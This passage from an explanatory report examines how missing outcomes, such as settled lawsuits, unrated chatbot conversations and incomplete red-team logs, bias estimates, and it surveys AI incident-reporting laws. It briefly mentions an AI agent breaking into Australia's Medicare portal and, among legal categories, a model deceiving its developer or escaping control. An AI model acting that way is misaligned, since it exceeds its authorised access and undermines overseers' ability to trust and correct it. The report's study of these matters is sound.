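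Variation in how often judges' cases settle suits Rao and colleagues' question of how mediation affects court delays and the firms involved. It is harder to use for predicting rulings, because the judge who encourages a settlement may also decide the case if the parties refuse. If settlement-prone judges also tend to favour plaintiffs, the assignment affects the ruling directly, and the ranges from different judges no longer refer to the same quantity. A court could avoid this by having one randomly assigned judge mediate and another decide. Even then, disputes that would settle under any mediator would never produce a ruling.

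### Worst-case bounds

Without any assumption about selection, a researcher can still calculate the highest and lowest possible win rates. The lower limit counts every settled case as a loss, and the upper limit counts every one as a win:

P(S = 1, Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(S = 1, Y = 1) + P(S = 0)

In the 12-state sample of civil cases described earlier, plaintiffs won 22%, lost 44% and settled 34%. They won 33% of the decided cases. If every case had been decided, the win rate could have been anywhere from 22% to 56%.

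The width of that range equals the share of cases that settled, so collecting more cases of the same kind wouldn't narrow it. If 10 of the 44 percentage points of recorded losses were really private settlements, the upper limit would rise to 66%.

#### Narrowing the range

The range narrows if we assume that settled cases were stronger on average than tried ones, as they were in the malpractice files and the medieval courts. Plaintiffs would then have won at least 33% of the settled cases at trial, and the overall range would be 33% to 56%.

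Sensitivity analysis shows how the answer changes as we assume the missing cases are less like the recorded ones. Here, the plaintiffs' odds of winning a decided case are 22 to 44, or 0.5. Let Γ be the largest factor by which the odds for settled cases could be higher or lower than that. If Γ is 2, the odds for settled cases lie between 0.25 and 1, so plaintiffs would have won between 20% and 50% of them. The overall win rate is then between 29% and 39%.

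| Assumption about the settled cases | Win rate if every case were decided |
|---|---|
| None | 22% to 56% |
| Plaintiffs would win between 10% and 90% of them | 25% to 53% |
| Their odds differ by a factor of at most 6 | 25% to 48% |
| Their odds differ by a factor of at most 2 | 29% to 39% |
| They are at least as strong as decided cases | 33% to 56% |
| They are at least as strong, and the factor is at most 6 | 33% to 48% |
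| They are the same as decided cases | 33% |

Evidence from other disputes can help us choose Γ. In the malpractice files, the odds that a claim involved an error were nearly six times as high for settled claims as for tried ones, so a factor of 2 would be hard to defend without evidence that these civil cases are less selective. The New York injury cases give some support to the assumption in the last row, although Helland and colleagues could also explain the results of those cases by selection.

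A wide range can still be enough to answer some questions. If every case in this sample had been decided, plaintiffs would have won fewer than half of them, unless their odds of winning were more than nine times as high in the cases that settled as in those that were actually decided. The range is much less useful to a lawyer who needs to know whether the win rate is 35% or 45%.

#### Training a model within the bounds

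A developer can also train a model on a range of possible outcomes. For lending, Valdrighi and colleagues propose using the ordinary penalty for accepted applicants, whose outcomes the lender knows. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets the lowest and highest plausible chances of repayment, and the penalty uses roughly whichever value makes the model's prediction look worse.

They prove that one round of this training can't move the model too far from the one that full information would have produced. For logistic regression:

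distance ≤ (R/k) × average of (1 − S)(u − l)

R is a limit on the size of the applicants' features, and k measures how steeply the penalty rises as the model moves away from its best setting. If the lender rejects 40% of applicants and knows nothing about them, the average is 0.4. Halving the width of the ranges would reduce it to 0.2. Data from earlier rounds can also narrow the ranges if each new model changes repayment rates by only a limited amount.

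The guarantee depends on the ranges being right. A lender who wrongly assumes that rejected applicants have at most a 50% chance of repaying will train a model that underestimates that chance.

### Improving a model without the missing outcomes

Sometimes a developer can prove that one model is better than another without knowing how accurate either is. Suppose a model predicts that plaintiffs will lose a certain kind of claim. Out of 100 such claims, plaintiffs won 60, lost 10 and settled 30. Even if plaintiffs would have lost all 30 settled claims, the model would be wrong about 60. A model that predicts wins would be wrong about at most 40, so it is better.

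Liu and colleagues extend this reasoning to accuracy for two groups of people and to a measure of fairness, the gap between the groups in how often the algorithm gives each decision. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of results that no algorithm could improve on in one respect without doing worse in another. To check whether an algorithm could be on the frontier, they fill in every missing outcome with the algorithm's own prediction, which is the most favourable assumption for it. If another algorithm still does better, the original can't be on the frontier, whatever the missing outcomes are.

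When an algorithm fails this check, one can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could help a regulator who wants to know whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Passing the check shows only that the algorithm might be on the frontier.

These results apply to yes-or-no outcomes and to particular measures of accuracy and fairness. They also require some recorded outcomes of both types for every kind of case, so they don't cover a kind of dispute that always settles. To locate the frontier exactly, Liu and colleagues have to assume ignorable selection and overlap, which weighting also requires. They are still working on a statistical test for the version without those assumptions, the software, and the first applications to real data.

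### Comparing the methods

For settled disputes, bounds with a stated limit on Γ are usually the easiest to defend, because readers can see how much each assumption affects the bounds and substitute their own.

| Method | What it needs besides recorded outcomes | Key assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | Features of the missing cases | Selection is ignorable, with overlap | Parties use hidden information, or a few cases get huge weights |
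| Doubly robust estimation | Features of the missing cases | As for weighting, with at least one of two models correct | Hidden information misleads both models |
| Heckman's correction | Features of the missing cases and a variable that affects only selection | Hidden factors follow a joint normal distribution | The variable also affects the outcome |
| Unseen settlement threshold | Proxies for costs and disagreement | Cases below a threshold amount settle | Cases settle for other reasons |
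| Leniency designs | Random assignment to different decision makers | Assignment affects the outcome only through the decision | The same judge affects both settlement and ruling |
| Contraction | Random assignment and a lenient decision maker | Caseloads are comparable | It can't test more lenient policies |
| Worst-case bounds | The number of missing cases | None about selection | The range is too wide to be useful |
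| Sensitivity analysis | The number of missing cases and a value for Γ | Missing cases differ by no more than Γ | Γ is too small |

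## What data would have to be collected instead?

Nobody knows how the settled cases in the 12-state sample of civil cases would have come out, so if every case had been decided, the plaintiff win rate could have been anywhere from 22% to 56%. A small random sample of the settled cases could narrow that range, but more rulings can't.

### Why a small random sample can beat a large record

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations in a month and satisfies the user in 60% of them. Satisfied users leave a rating 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 1% of the time. The developer receives 160,000 ratings, and 75% of them are positive. The margin of error for that many ratings is only about 0.2 percentage points, but the figure is 15 points too high, and collecting ten times as many ratings at the same rates would not correct it.

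Now suppose the developer picks 1,000 conversations at random and finds out whether each one satisfied the user. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the satisfaction rate and n is the sample size. The margin is about 3 percentage points, regardless of how many users volunteer a rating. Even 11 randomly chosen conversations would have a typical error of about 15 points, no worse than that of the 160,000 ratings.

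A developer who asks a sample of users whether they were satisfied needs nearly all of them to answer. If 700 of 1,000 users reply and 420 of them are satisfied, the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 42% to 72%. Persuading the other 300 to answer would help more than sending the question to another 10,000 people, because about 30% of those would ignore it too. Annotators could read all 1,000 transcripts instead, but they would record their own opinions, and a user may be satisfied with an answer that an annotator marks as wrong.

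An audit can also repair an existing record. In the dashboard-camera example, plaintiffs won 25% of the 400 decided disputes, and the other 600 claims settled. Suppose reviewers watch the footage for 100 of the settled claims, chosen at random, and conclude that a court would have decided 83 of them for the plaintiff. The estimate for all 1,000 claims is then:

win rate = 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 83% = 60%

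If the reviewers are right about each claim, the margin of error is about 4 points.

Random samples are poor at finding rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, an audit of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. If the 1,000 conversations are spread evenly over 20 subjects, each subject has only 50, which gives a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. Developers would therefore still need red-team logs and incident reports.

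### Settled cases

Researchers need a substitute for the rulings missing from settled cases, because a court can't stop a random sample of parties from settling. Lenders don't have this limit, since they can approve a few applicants at random and see whether they repay.

| Source | Who holds it | Main cost | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' closed-claim files | Insurers | Negotiating access and reading the files | Each insurer has its own settlement policy, and its staff wrote the file |
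| Confidential settlement reports | The court or agency that collects them | One form per case | The amount reflects bargaining as well as merit |
| Dockets that code settlement as an outcome | Courts | A new form, and labelling of old entries | Parties may describe the ending vaguely |
| Expert rulings on settled files | Researchers with access to the files | Hours of expert time per case | Experts are not a court |

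Closed-claim files are the most useful of these because they contain evidence that was available to the parties but not to the model, though they are slow to read. At the pace of the physicians who reviewed malpractice claims for Studdert and colleagues, three reviewers would need a total of about 1,440 hours to assess 300 files.

Settlement reports like New York's closing statements are much cheaper to collect, but the amount paid doesn't show how likely the plaintiff was to win. A payment of $40,000 could reflect a 50% chance of winning $80,000 or a near-certain chance of winning $40,000.

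Courts could improve their dockets by asking parties who dismiss a case to tick one of three boxes: settled with a payment, settled without one, or abandoned. That would remove much of the ambiguity that led Alexander and colleagues to calculate settlement rates from 30% to 63% for the same federal cases. Freilich argues that procedural rules determine what AI systems can learn. The rule on dismissals is one example, and it would be easy to change. The boxes would improve forecasts of how cases end, but they wouldn't show who would have won in court.

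Researchers could ask experts directly how each settled dispute would have been decided. The nearest existing example is the cardiac-arrest data that Shen and colleagues used. Experts read patient summaries with identifying details removed and estimated each patient's chance of recovery. They chose from seven categories, each with a range of probabilities, from no chance of recovery to more likely than not. Lawyers reviewing settled files could use a similar scale, so they wouldn't have to name a winner in a close case.

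Shen and colleagues point out that two experts can disagree without either having made a mistake, because the outcome may have been uncertain. They also found that training their model to match the experts more closely generally made it less accurate on patients with known outcomes. A developer has to decide how much of that accuracy to give up for agreement with the experts' informed guesses about the other patients. Collecting those guesses took substantial clinical effort, and the researchers don't suggest that every hospital should do it.

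An expert reading a settled file hears no witnesses, and the file stops where the parties stopped investigating. Researchers can estimate the resulting error by mixing in files from decided disputes with the ruling removed. Suppose the experts pick the plaintiff in 80% of the cases that plaintiffs won and 30% of those they lost. If the experts then pick the plaintiff in 65% of the settled files, the share w that plaintiffs would really have won satisfies:

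0.65 = 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w)

This gives a w of 70%. But experts may make different errors on settled files, which often contain less evidence than files from cases that went to trial.

### Preferences, ties and disagreement

Developers already control their preference data, so most of the remedy is to stop discarding it. They could store every judgment as the annotator made it, including "no preference", "both bad" and "can't tell", along with who made it and the order of the two responses. Storing this costs almost nothing. To measure how often annotators disagree, developers would also need several people to judge the same comparison. Asking three people about every comparison would triple the cost of annotation, but asking three about a random tenth would add only 20% and still give an estimate.

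The developer could also reserve part of the budget for prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. It could then choose the remaining prompts by any criterion, such as difficulty, and use the random prompts to check whether that choice had distorted the reward model.

Comparisons can be biased with or without a tie button. Tired annotators can press the button to avoid thinking, or may choose at random if there isn't one. A developer can test for random choices by showing some comparisons twice with the order reversed. Annotators who choose at random will pick the same response only half the time, and those who always pick the response on the left will pick a different response each time.

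### Every red-team attempt

A useful red-team log would have an entry for every attempt, including those that failed. Before each attempt, testers would record the target and the version of the system. Afterwards, they would record the response, the judge's decision and the reason for stopping. Developers and their contractors hold this information. Software can capture most of it, so the biggest problem is probably security, because a complete log of attacks and near-misses would also show attackers what to try.

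The stopping rule can greatly change the apparent failure rate. Suppose 5% of attempts on a system succeed, and each of many teams stops at its first success. A team that succeeds on its first attempt has a success rate of 100%, while one that needs 40 attempts has a rate of 2.5%. The teams' rates will average about 16%, three times the true rate. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives roughly 5%, but only if the log includes the teams that gave up without succeeding.

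Complete logging may also change how testers behave. Testers judged by their success rate may avoid attempts that seem unlikely to work, even though such attempts sometimes reveal new kinds of failure. A company could also add hundreds of easy prompts to lower its failure rate. Reporting attempts and failures separately for each target would make this easier to spot.

### Exposure as well as harm

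Companies that develop and deploy AI systems have the usage figures needed to turn incident counts into rates. Mengesha and colleagues propose a standard form for the question: among a defined group with a defined exposure, how many harms of a defined kind occur in each period? To answer it, a company would have to report both the number of harms and the amount of exposure. The researchers recommend giving no estimate when nobody has usable data and experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

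Companies should also report what share of their conversations they reviewed. Suppose one company reviews a random 1% of its conversations and finds 10 violations, while another of the same size reviews a random 10% and finds 50. The second company reports five times as many violations, but the estimated totals are 1,000 for the first company and 500 for the second. If regulators and journalists see only the raw counts, the second company has a reason to review less.

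Counting incidents doesn't explain why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools, such as a web browser. Some of this would go into the incident report, and investigators could request the rest. Public databases usually lack sensitive details, such as an agent's written reasoning, because nobody has to supply them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that two of the main databases offered no incentive to report anything, and it recommends a legal duty to report.

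### What the law requires

Some legal duties now exist, but they cover few incidents. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | In force | Are reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | EU AI Office | Since August 2025 | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | National authorities | Originally due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules | No duty to publish |
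| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Since January 2026 | No, but yearly summaries start in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 | No, but yearly summaries start in 2028 |

Under the EU's two duties, reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine them. They also criticise the definition of a "serious incident" for excluding many harms that most people would consider serious.

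In June, the European Parliament announced in *AI Act* (2026) that it had approved changes to the law, and the Council gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The changes give standalone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), and move other high-risk deadlines to 2028. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so the postponement probably delays most of the article's practical effect too. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU has mainly gained time. Regulators can still ask questions in the meantime, and the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

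The two American laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that few companies reach. SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York allows 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Both states require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers that fail to report face fines of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. New York opened registration for large developers in November 2026, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted incident reporting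 requirements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A critical safety incident is a narrow category. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
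- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

An agent's break-in to Australia's Medicare portal would probably not qualify, because it injured nobody and did little direct damage. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were millions of bad responses in conversations about self-harm, and most of those would probably not qualify either.

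Even complete reports under these laws wouldn't be enough to calculate a failure rate. Both states ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. They don't ask how much people used the model or how the developer found the problem. The deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident or, in New York, has good reason to believe it happened, so a company that never searches its old logs may have nothing to report.

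### Confidentiality

Some of the data are missing because people wanted privacy. An injured person may not want neighbours to read about the injury or the money, and may have accepted secrecy in return for a higher payment. Defendants worry that a published settlement will attract more claims.

Publishing settlements would also change which cases settle. In the earlier example of Priest and Klein's model, the parties go to trial if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance differ by more than 20 percentage points. Suppose publicity would bring new claims that cost the defendant another 10% of the damages. A secret settlement also avoids that cost, so the parties go to trial only if the gap is more than 30 points. If the law made all settlements public, parties whose estimates were 25 points apart would go to trial instead of settling, and their cases would be added to the record of decided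 disputes.

Supporters of disclosure can argue that secrecy favours whoever litigates most often. An insurer knows what it paid on thousands of similar claims, but a cyclist with a broken wrist sees only the offer made to her. Secret settlements can also hide a danger from the next person it injures.

Much of this conflict disappears if the parties report in confidence to a court or agency. New York's injury cases mostly settle even though lawyers have to file closing statements. An agency could publish, for each kind of claim, how many cases settled and how reviewers rated the strength of a random sample of them. A developer could use those figures to estimate the selection ratio and correct a model's probabilities without seeing anyone's file. But if a county had only one surgical settlement that year, even a total would identify the patient. The agency would have to merge or withhold small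 groups, so the rarest kinds of dispute would again be missing from the data.

Chatbot users have a stronger objection to audits than litigants do. People who press a feedback button choose to send something to the developer, but a random audit includes conversations that users may have thought nobody would read. Even if the chance of selection is only 1 in 10,000, it doesn't protect the privacy of someone whose conversation about an illness or a marriage is in the sample. Users who expect staff to read their messages may also stop raising such subjects, which would change what the audit measures.

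Letting users opt out respects their wishes but brings back selection effects, because the people who refuse may be the ones with the most sensitive conversations. A developer can reduce the intrusion by removing names, limiting who may read the sample and deleting it soon afterwards. With those protections, there is a fairly strong case for auditing 1,000 conversations, since many developers already store far more than that, but only a weak case for publishing them.

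Companies that report incidents also have interests to protect. Both American laws exempt individual reports from public-records requests, and the yearly summaries must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies may describe a failure more frankly in a confidential report, and publishing the details could help attackers. But outsiders can't check the summaries against the original reports.

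Officials can share the reports among themselves. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators to pass them securely between states. The public would learn more if the summaries also gave total model use and the number of conversations companies had reviewed. But with so few companies covered, readers might easily guess which one had the incident.
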